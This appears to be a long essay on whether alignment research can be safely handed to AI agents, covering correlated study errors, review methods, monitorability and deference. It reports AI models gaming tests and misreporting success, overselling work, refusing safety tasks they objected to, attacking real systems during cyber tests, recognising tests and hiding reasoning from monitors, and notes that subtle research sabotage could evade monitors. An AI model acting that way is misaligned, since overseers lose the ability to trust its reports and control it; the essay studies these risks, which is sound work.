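Some of these problems would get worse once agents designed the measures as well as the methods. A flaw in a measure affects every later study that tries to improve the score. Agents already cut corners even when they aren't scheming. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

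The reasons don't have equal support. Researchers have measured shared mistakes between models, and anyone can calculate the volume of research, but the worry about arguments beyond human understanding concerns later systems. People may also discount unreliable research rather than trust it too much. A million AI papers might then change their minds about as much as a few thousand human ones would. That would waste a lot of compute, but it would be much less dangerous than false confidence.

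### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Suppose ten studies test whether a model is dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that ruins every study. All ten are then wrong together at least 5% of the time, nearly 500,000 times as often as before. Each study can still have a 20% error rate, with five percentage points coming from the shared flaw and the rest from ordinary mistakes. Someone who checked each study's error rate separately would see no difference between the two cases.

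To see how this affects a safety assessment, suppose that people initially think the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a safe model always passes.

| Evidence that the model passed | Chance that a dangerous model passes everything | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Ten studies with the shared flaw | 5% | 4.8% |
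| A hundred studies with the shared flaw | 5% | 4.8% |
| Ten with the shared flaw, plus one that doesn't rely on the theory | 1% | 1% |

Adding ninety more studies of the same kind does not reduce the risk here, but adding one study on a different basis cuts it to about a fifth. AI labour makes it easy to produce a lot of research, but this result suggests that more research of the same kind won't make up for doubts about its reliability.

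A fairly weak correlation is enough to cause the problem. In the example, the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.21. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for the errors of human forecasters, and found an average of 0.77 among three older AI models on 568 forecasting questions. The comparison is loose, because forecasting errors vary in size while the studies in the example are either right or wrong. But if the correlation in the example were 0.77, there would be a 16% chance of a flaw that ruined all ten studies.

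In practice nobody knows that probability or can work it out from the ten studies. It can also change suddenly. For instance, many studies might assume that a model can't influence its own training, and the first model able to do so would invalidate them all at once. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they used data from years in which house prices had only risen to estimate how many mortgages would default together.

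Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as diagrams that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. These help with dependencies that somebody has noticed. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers for people to combine, but then the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

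Testing a drug on patients is more informative than testing it on cells in a dish, but it might kill the patients. Charlie Griffin applies this trade-off to AI in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, arguing that some alignment claims are "unsafe to verify" because the direct test is to build the dangerous system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Capability researchers have less dangerous ways to test their work. A company that wanted an AI to be good at making money could reward it first for profits in a simulated trading account, then for profits in a real one, and then for raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each test is more direct than the last, and riskier. Even with the riskiest test, an irresponsible company could probably fail several times and learn from it. Griffin means only that the feedback itself wouldn't be the danger,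 not that this would be a safe way to build AI.

Safe tests of alignment are indirect. Researchers can check whether a method keeps a weak model honest, but the method has to work on a model that has a real chance to take over, which the weak model never has. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether models improve gradually. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can learn a good deal about the next model by testing today's. A reader replied that progress so far has been fast but continuous. That is somewhat reassuring, although models could improve gradually and still reach a point where one is able to escape for the first time.

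Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this difference will determine which research speeds up. Capability gains are easy to score and hard to fake, so developers can train agents to produce them. Frontier models' scores on one coding benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly lack such scores, and the ones they have may be misleading. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, readings of its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%.

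Lermen's claim seems right about the parts of alignment research that have no score, but it is too broad for the field as a whole. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* discusses agents that investigate a model for bad behaviour or hidden aims. Researchers run these agents many times in an "auditing game", count how often they succeed, and see which tools help most. Chen and colleagues also had usable scores for all the faults in their trial.

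*Automation collapse* argues that people can't avoid the difficult judgements by letting agents invent alignment methods and accepting those that produce well-behaved models in tests. People still design the agent that searches for methods, the environment it works in and the tests used to select methods, which together amount to one large recipe for making safe AI. The designers need an argument that this recipe would catch an unsafe model, just as they would if they had written the alignment method by hand.

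If the tests include honeypots (situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody will notice), the developer has to explain why a bad model would fall for one of them and why the agent would find that one. A developer who can explain both might do better to train a simple attacker model to search for honeypots, since a simpler system is easier to analyse and might work with weaker AI. The trial by Wen and colleagues shows why these explanations matter, because its hidden labels looked like a sound test until agents worked out how to recover them.

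Alternatively, people could read the agents' methods and reasoning as well as their results. According to *Automation collapse*, this might be a good plan, but developers should settle beforehand who will do the reading and what evidence will satisfy them. Bad evidence can also make a safe model look unsafe. For example, an agent could find an odd wording that makes a mostly aligned model misbehave, and a reviewer might wrongly take this as a sign that the model has hidden aims.

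### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith accepts many of these worries but still thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can evaluate some research just by checking whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what it means, but they can make predictions and run further experiments. Biologists and physicists have a strong record of evaluating research this way. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, and their record there is much weaker.

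Most of the alignment research Carlsmith has in mind is normal science. His first goal is to have AIs that can do this research as well as the best human researchers, which is much less ambitious than aligning a superintelligence.

Once AIs can do the empirical work, people could use huge amounts of it to get better at judging the conceptual work. Agents could run large trials of oversight methods, study models' internal workings, and find out when good behaviour in one setting carries over to another. People could then judge a conceptual argument partly by what they know about the system that produced it, much as they already trust a physics textbook because they know who wrote it.

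The trials so far support the first part of his reply, because ordinary experiments distinguished a method that carried over to new settings from one that hadn't been shown to. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for reducing deception also made a model safer in a separate audit of longer conversations, and that it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried in production gave no clear gain.

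A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual insight. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Scientists could repeat both experiments forever and get the same two answers, so someone had to think of an explanation. The reader's was that one of the teams had not measured what it thought it had.

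Carlsmith replied that it doesn't matter how much insight an idea takes, as long as people can test it once somebody proposes it. This is a good answer for ideas that an AI does propose. The reader then asked what happens when someone asks an AI whether a paper is missing anything important. People can usually check a gap that the AI names, but they can't check its judgment that the paper looks fine.

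AI reviewers seem to be weakest at noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system asked whether they had.

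Carlsmith also concedes that capability research may be easier to automate, because companies can ultimately judge it by revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine diverse results into an accurate estimate of risk. He hopes people will be able to do this mostly by themselves for the first good AI researchers.

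Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than he first appears to. He is probably right that people can check most individual reports about what happened in an experiment. His reply is weakest on how to draw a conclusion about a new model from thousands of such reports, which is the step where Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors.

Bowkis and colleagues also consider the methods he relies on. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to fuzzy ones. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But somebody would need to judge the new tests to find out whether it had, which is the original problem. They suggest practising on cases with known answers, such as problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, or tasks that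 experts can judge and non-experts can't. The other method is to improve the judging, by choosing and training judges better or by getting AIs to help them.

### What different checks catch

People who check AI research have several methods available, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by separate teams | Coding mistakes, lucky results, unreported choices | Assumptions that the teams share |
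| Planted errors | Weaknesses in the reviewers | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Formal proof and executed code | Faulty deductions and arithmetic | A correct answer to the wrong question |
| Breaking a claim into parts | A weak step in a long argument | Connections between the parts |
| Debate between AIs | Errors that an opponent can point out | Errors that neither debater notices |

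Replication is the obvious use for cheap AI labour. Rerunning the same code catches very little, so it is better to give a second team only the question and let it design its own experiment. The team should also use a model from another developer, although this helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

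Letting the teams vote can even make things worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Similarly, Litvak found that the best system alone caught 71 errors, while all the systems together caught 93. It therefore makes more sense to ask several AIs for objections and investigate any serious ones than to count how many approve.

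To know how much to trust a clean review, people need to measure how often reviewers catch errors, which they can do by planting some. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. The best caught 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and the strongest systems caught more than half of the subtle errors. Longer instructions raised one system's detection rate by more than 30 percentage points with the same model and tools, so AI systems need good instructions for reviewing research as much as for doing it.

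Planted errors can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors reviewers have missed. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones, so they missed about six. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only objective errors that a reviewer could locate, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted source. They didn't test whether reviewers notice a missing control experiment or a doubtful interpretation, which are closer to the errors that matter most in a safety assessment.

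False alarms need measuring separately. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, people examined all 316 problems that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers and decided which were real. Most systems in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues had low rates of false alarms, except when they objected to mathematics. Those objections were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

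Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder exercise, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors throughout a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team could put the same faulty assumption in twenty reports instead of a different error in each. That would test whether reviewers can catch the kind of mistake in the ten-study example, and it seems the most useful proposal on their list to try soon.

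Computer-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee, but as with the mathematics manuscripts, the guarantee covers only the exact statement in the code. Running code to check calculations is less ambitious and much more widely useful. On the astrophysics papers, giving Claude tools as well as detailed instructions raised its detection rate by 12 percentage points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical errors.

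Breaking a claim into parts lets people check an argument that is too long to judge as a whole. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be to check whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a reviewer that had to fetch each cited paper caught 47% of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. One of those other systems could have fetched the papers but never did, so required checks are evidently more reliable than optional ones.

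Other parts of the claim stay fuzzy however finely people divide it. For example, someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately faulty model is to a new model that may have different faults. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a claim helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But they know of no satisfactory way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

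Debate between AIs can help a judge reach a right answer the judge couldn't find alone, but this relies on false claims being easier to attack than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and a range of AI models as judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, once before reading a debate and once after.

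Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while having a single AI argue for one answer didn't improve it. Even after the debate, more than four in ten judges were wrong on questions with only two possible answers. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting. Most weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

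The earlier results that Carro and colleagues review are also mixed. Debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Training models through debate has reduced reward hacking (gaming the score), but in another experiment the debaters learned to exploit their AI judge. Human juries might be a good way to settle a few important questions, but a developer could hardly use them for thousands.

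A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. Theorists have made some progress on this known weakness of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops this work for tasks without exact answers, and its guarantees depend on the human judgements that settle the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that a debater can win with a true claim and still present the evidence in a way that leads the judge to a conclusion the debater has chosen. In a safety assessment, for example, a judge might correctly accept that a model passed a test but overestimate how much the test matters.

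### Budgeting human review

Human reviewers won't be able to read everything the AI systems write. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times the 100 million or so words that 1,000 full-time reviewers could read. This ratio overstates the problem in one way, since most of the tokens would be the agents' working notes, and people don't read all of a human colleague's notes. But Lermen expects reviewers to check less carefully once the first few rounds of results turn out well.

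Suppose that agents produce 5,000 reports, and ten reviewers have five weeks, or 2,000 hours in total, to check them. A careful reading takes five hours, so they could read 400 reports, or 8%. If they chose those at random, they would probably miss most of the reports that affect the decision. The hours below are only an illustration of a better way to divide the time.

| Use of reviewers' time | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
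|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions, datasets and tests that many reports share | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Reports on which the safety assessment most depends | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| Random sample of all reports | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Serious objections from AI reviewers | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Planting errors and scoring the reviewers | | | 100 |

Reviewers spend the most time on assumptions that many reports share, because a flaw in one of those can do the most damage. If 500 reports use the same honesty test, 40 hours spent checking the test can catch a flaw that affects all of them. Reading the 500 reports would take 2,500 hours, and a reviewer might still never ask whether the test measures honesty. Developers can make shared assumptions easier to find by requiring every report to list the datasets, tests, models and main assumptions it relies on. A simple program can then count how often each one appears.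 The lists will leave out any assumption that nobody noticed, so some reviewers should come from outside the field.

Reviewers use the random sample to estimate how good the other reports are. If they find no serious errors in 60 reports, they can be 95% confident that they would find them in fewer than about 5% of all the reports. If they catch only 70% of the serious errors planted to test them, the limit rises to about 7%, or 350 of the 5,000 reports. If, at that catch rate, they find serious errors in six of the 60, the best estimate is about 700 faulty reports. Hunting for all of those by hand would be pointless, so the developer should send the whole batch back or give it much less weight in the assessment.

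AI reviewers could read all 5,000 reports once for about $1,500, since the best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper. But that system made 512 comments on ten papers. At that rate it would make 256,000 comments on the reports, and people would need more than 21,000 hours to spend five minutes on each. Other agents should therefore test the objections first, by running the code or repeating the calculation, and pass on to people only those that would change a conclusion the assessment uses. People should also check a few of the objections the agents dismissed, since the agents may all make the same mistake.

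Bowkis and colleagues suggest a method called compactification, in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The accuracy of its predictions determines the first agent's score. People would then have much less to read and fewer results to combine. However, the score measures only how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a mistake shared across the original research.

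Developers can also commission fewer reports. In the ten-study example, going from ten similar studies to a hundred didn't reduce the risk. A developer with enough reviewers for 400 reports may gain little from the other 4,600, and would do better to spend some of the compute for those on a few studies that rely on different assumptions.

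## Deciding how far to trust the AI researchers

Most of the checks so far deal with honest mistakes. Before a developer gives AI researchers more work or more freedom, it also has to consider that they may not be honest.

Bad research can come from an AI that lacks ability, one that doesn't try hard or oversells its work, or one that is scheming. An AI that lacks ability needs easier tasks or more training. One that oversells its work needs training that doesn't reward work just for looking good. If an AI is scheming, the developer should stop relying on its research.

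### How each failure shows in the research

Suppose agents carry out the earlier brief on lie detection and wrongly report that probes work better than a second model that reads the conversation.

If the agents lacked ability, they may have followed every rule and still missed a scientific problem. For example, heavy pressure might have confused the model about the facts, so that the probe learned to detect confusion instead of lying. The report would match the logs, and if a reviewer asked the agents whether anything was wrong, they would sincerely say no.

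If the agents oversold their work, their report would differ from the logs. For example, the agents might have tried forty probes, mentioned only the best one, skipped the hardest checks and called the result robust. A reviewer could discover this by reading the logs, or perhaps just by asking the agents.

Scheming agents might deliver a probe that passes every test in the brief but misses the kind of lie they expect to tell later. A single failure like this would look like a lack of ability. People might become suspicious only after many results, if the mistakes kept helping the agents or their successors.

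| Cause of bad research | Test that could reveal it | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Problems that people have solved but the AI hasn't seen | Solved problems may be easier than open ones |
| Low effort or overselling | Comparing the report with the logs, and asking a fresh copy of the AI what is missing | The copy may believe the report |
| Scheming | Realistic opportunities to sabotage research | The AI may recognise the test or wait for a better opportunity |

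There is plenty of evidence of overselling. Ryan Greenblatt describes it in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could do other work while it waited for slow operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model's summary made keeping the old functions sound like a deliberate choice for compatibility, but when Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

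In another case, he had several agents try to raise a score, and one of them blatantly cheated. He then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model didn't clearly flag the cheating, though it identified it immediately when he asked. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded work that looked successful, and that the models learned habits that make work look that way. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. Using a separate AI as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the first AI's write-up, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Measures he designed for the particular faults fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. A funder with thousands of briefs couldn't give each one that much attention.

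This is mainly one person's experience, with older models on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would become much less common within a year. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer, which include much of the alignment research that people most want help with.

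### Why a lack of ability may be hardest to notice

AIs also oversell their ordinary work, where people are likely to catch it. Customers complain when a program doesn't run, so companies have a reason to fix it. But a lack of ability on hard alignment problems might cause no trouble anywhere else. An AI could be honest, hard-working and excellent at everything people can check, and its solutions to the hardest problems could still be wrong while looking right to everybody, including the AI. Monitoring its reasoning for deception wouldn't reveal the problem, because the AI wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

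Suppose an AI solves 30% of these problems, and people accept all of its correct solutions and 80% of its wrong ones. They would accept 86% of its solutions, but only about 35% of those would be correct. Training the AI not to oversell its solutions could even make people more complacent if they took its honesty as a sign that the solutions were right.

METR (2026) saw a mild version of this when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model completed some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could complete. But on a more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR's staff could tell, but reviewers might not notice such mistakes in a field where experts disagree about the right measure.

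Scheming is probably harder to rule out by testing than a lack of ability. An AI that lacks ability doesn't adapt to the tests, so a good set of solved problems will keep exposing its weaknesses. A scheming AI might do very well on those problems and sabotage only the work that matters. A lack of ability is probably the hardest failure to notice when people only read the research.

Greenblatt names several possible futures. In "Slopolis", capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, and this is the hardest safety problem. In "Lurkville", the AIs are scheming and nobody has caught them, so Lurkville looks just like "Easyland", where nothing is seriously wrong. He expected something closest to Slopolis around the time that AI research becomes fully automated, but was much more worried about scheming after that.

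### How models have behaved in tests

*Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. UK AISI gave Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company, with tasks that involved adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of future models. A model that wanted to protect its successors' freedom could have weakened a safeguard or put a subtle bug into the tools for overseeing them.

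None of the models committed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks because they objected to the direction of the research, their part in their own training or the scope of the changes. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, though a handoff could still fail if the AIs refused too many tasks.

UK AISI also tried to make the simulation realistic. When it ran tasks from its staff's ordinary use of Claude in the simulation, the models couldn't reliably tell the results from real use. The models could still tell the alignment tests from ordinary work when asked to, so the tasks themselves were revealing that they were tests. UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which these tests might miss.

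Even a perfectly realistic test would leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that commits no sabotage in 300 trials could still commit it in just under 1% of cases, which would mean almost 100 acts of sabotage if 10,000 agents each had one similar opportunity.

Models have behaved much worse in some cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would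 be harmful, so its answers to questions about ethics were a poor guide to what it would do in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt to conceal what they did. These cases look more like excessive determination to finish a task than like scheming. That trait is still worrying in an automated researcher, which might break the rules of its brief to get a better result.

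Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no other case as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so Anthropic had to rely on Claude's judgement about the behaviour of Claude models.

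### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers can also look for misconduct while an agent is working. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), using one frontier AI to monitor another is now typical. The monitor may read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works.

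In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, UK AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examined how such oversight might get worse. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed only six-minute problems. Mathematics may not be representative of other kinds of reasoning, but the result suggests that a model could work out a fairly complicated plan without writing any of it down.

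In simulated tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at evading some forms of oversight when researchers told them to try. Many models now suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew about a monitor.

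In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over what it wrote. These are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Progress that makes AI systems better at alignment research may therefore also make it harder to see what they are doing.

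UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Sabotaging research might be easy to hide and take little reasoning. For example, an agent could choose a slightly unsuitable dataset, which would give a monitor little to detect.

### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence of this kind to assess the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Among other limitations, it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.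 The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

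Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote but did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback.

Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but gives a developer little reason to expand a handoff. The argument that a model is too weak to do catastrophic harm becomes less convincing as the model improves, and full deference requires very capable models. The argument may also stop holding soon, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

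### Three ways to hand over the remaining work

A developer can trust AI researchers with some tasks and not others. It could stop checking routine experiments, for example, while people continued to decide which models to build. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this partial deference, and predicts that deference on particular tasks will become important well before full deference.

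A developer could hand over the remaining safety work in three main ways. One is to give a single AI system the whole job of making superintelligence safe. People would have to make the decision only once, but the AI would have to stay trustworthy throughout a very long and difficult task.

The developer could instead ask the AI to build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same. Each handoff would cover less work, but the risks would add up. With a 5% chance of failure at each of ten handoffs, the chance of at least one failure would be 40%. If each AI halved the risk for the next one, that chance would fall to about 10%.

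An AI could also advise people on whether to trust it with either of those jobs, perhaps after running experiments for months. This is circular if people take the AI's word for it, but less so if they can check its evidence. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale by including Claude's review of the risk assessment in its risk report.

### What an AI would have to show

Handing over the research would make the situation safer only if the AI were more trustworthy than the people it replaced and more capable at everything relevant to the job. Developers could test its ability by working with it for several months. They could also leave a year of safety research out of a version's training data and see whether it rediscovered the results.

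Trustworthiness is harder to establish, and developers could combine several arguments for it. The most direct is that the AI isn't faking good behaviour and will watch for changes in its own goals. Another is that many AIs could monitor one another, so any that wanted to misbehave would have to coordinate without being reported. This would offer little protection if they were all copies of one model with the same hidden aim.

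Developers could also argue that more human research on whether to hand over alignment research would hardly change the answer, because AIs under human control had already studied the question so much. To check this, people would sample the AIs' records, raise objections and see whether the AIs had already considered them. Developers could also promise AIs rewards for good work and for reporting other AIs' misconduct, but this would help only if the AIs believed the promise and wanted something people could offer.

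Redwood Research sets a more specific target. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must do good work even on confusing questions where nobody can check the answer. They must accept correction and shutdown through official channels, and their judgement must be about as good as that of top human experts in safety research. They must also stay this way while thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies run for months at perhaps 50 times human speed.

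The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation is good enough to make the next one more trustworthy. The example above, in which every AI halves the risk, is a simple version. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to get into.

The AIs would also need enough time. Suppose a company that put all its AI labour into capabilities could, in six months, build AI strong enough to protect it from dangerous rivals. If every two hours of that work required another hour to keep the new systems trustworthy, the job would take nine months. The company would then need a three-month lead over a rival that skipped the safety work. Redwood thinks the safety work could be negligible or many times as much as the capabilities work. It guesses that AIs that started out good enough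 would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, partly because they could find ways to gain more time.

### Why Redwood would not wait for smarter AIs

Redwood Research would hand over alignment research to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability for the job. It expects weaker AIs to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. People could also keep them under control for longer before the handoff, and someone who stole or misused one could do less damage. A company might still prefer to wait for a much more capable AI, which could finish the work faster and make fewer mistakes.

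Redwood also thinks the extra speed would matter little. Suppose people need six months to prepare and check the first AIs, and the work after that would take human researchers two years. AIs at 20 times human speed would finish it in about five weeks, and AIs at 500 times human speed in a day and a half. Waiting for the faster AIs would save about five weeks out of seven months, and nothing if people needed five more weeks to check them. The slower AIs could also decide later whether to hand over to faster ones.

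The job might require an AI that learns from as little experience as a top human expert does. Such an AI could train on far more experience than any person ever has and quickly become superhuman, so an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires might already be very dangerous. Redwood tentatively thinks the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but says the possibility makes deference look substantially less attractive.

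### Whether people could check in time

Even if these conditions are the right ones, a developer may be unable to show that an AI meets them before it has to decide. The tests would have to predict how the AI behaves on work that people can't check, at a scale that they can't try even once beforehand. Redwood Research expects this to be a "huge mess" if people have only a few months, because designing good tests takes human judgement that is hard to speed up. It would be much easier with a few years.

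Redwood's plan also assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming and with AIs that behave differently in tests. UK AISI's results suggest that both assumptions are getting harder to check. The plan is therefore much more useful for making sure that honest AIs are good enough than for finding out whether they are honest.

Redwood argues that control will stop working once AIs are capable enough, and that companies under pressure may have no better option than deferring to AIs before then. It doesn't claim that a rushed handoff would be safe, and it would much rather have more time. This is a reasonable answer for a company that has run out of options, but it also means that a company might hand over without good evidence that the conditions hold, because it expects every alternative to be worse.

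### Halting when the evidence is bad

Many people would say that a developer should stop if it can't trust the results. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. It resumed most of its evaluations about eight weeks after reporting the incident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

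UK AISI had no competitor who would gain from the pause. OpenAI also halted some of its training in 2026, but a company that stopped for six months might lose its lead to a less careful one. Redwood would ideally have companies prove that each step is safe before taking it, but thinks this is unlikely.

The argument from competition depends heavily on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose a company thinks handing over now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a six-month halt would lower this to 10%. If a rival overtook it during the halt, the risk would be 40%. Halting would then be safer as long as the chance of being overtaken was below one in three. If the rival's risk were also 20%, halting would be safer unless the rival was certain to overtake, in which case the risks would be equal. Every company has a motive to believe its rivals are more reckless, so someone outside the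 company should make these estimates.

Redwood worries that companies will put off a handoff because it sounds frightening, yet continue to build more powerful AI. They would then have to make the same decision later about systems that are harder to understand. Evidence too weak to justify expanding the handoff is probably also too weak to justify training a much more capable model.

### When to expand, hold or stop

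The table applies to one kind of work at a time, such as improving monitors or writing safety assessments. A developer should expand the handoff only if the evidence in every row supports it, and should stop it if any result falls in the last column. Otherwise, the agents can continue their current assignments under the same checks.

Stopping should mean withdrawing the agents from that work, rechecking earlier results that depended on them, and pausing the training of stronger models until people understand what went wrong. The developer should set the exact thresholds in advance, and people who wouldn't lose money from a halt should decide whether the AI has met them.

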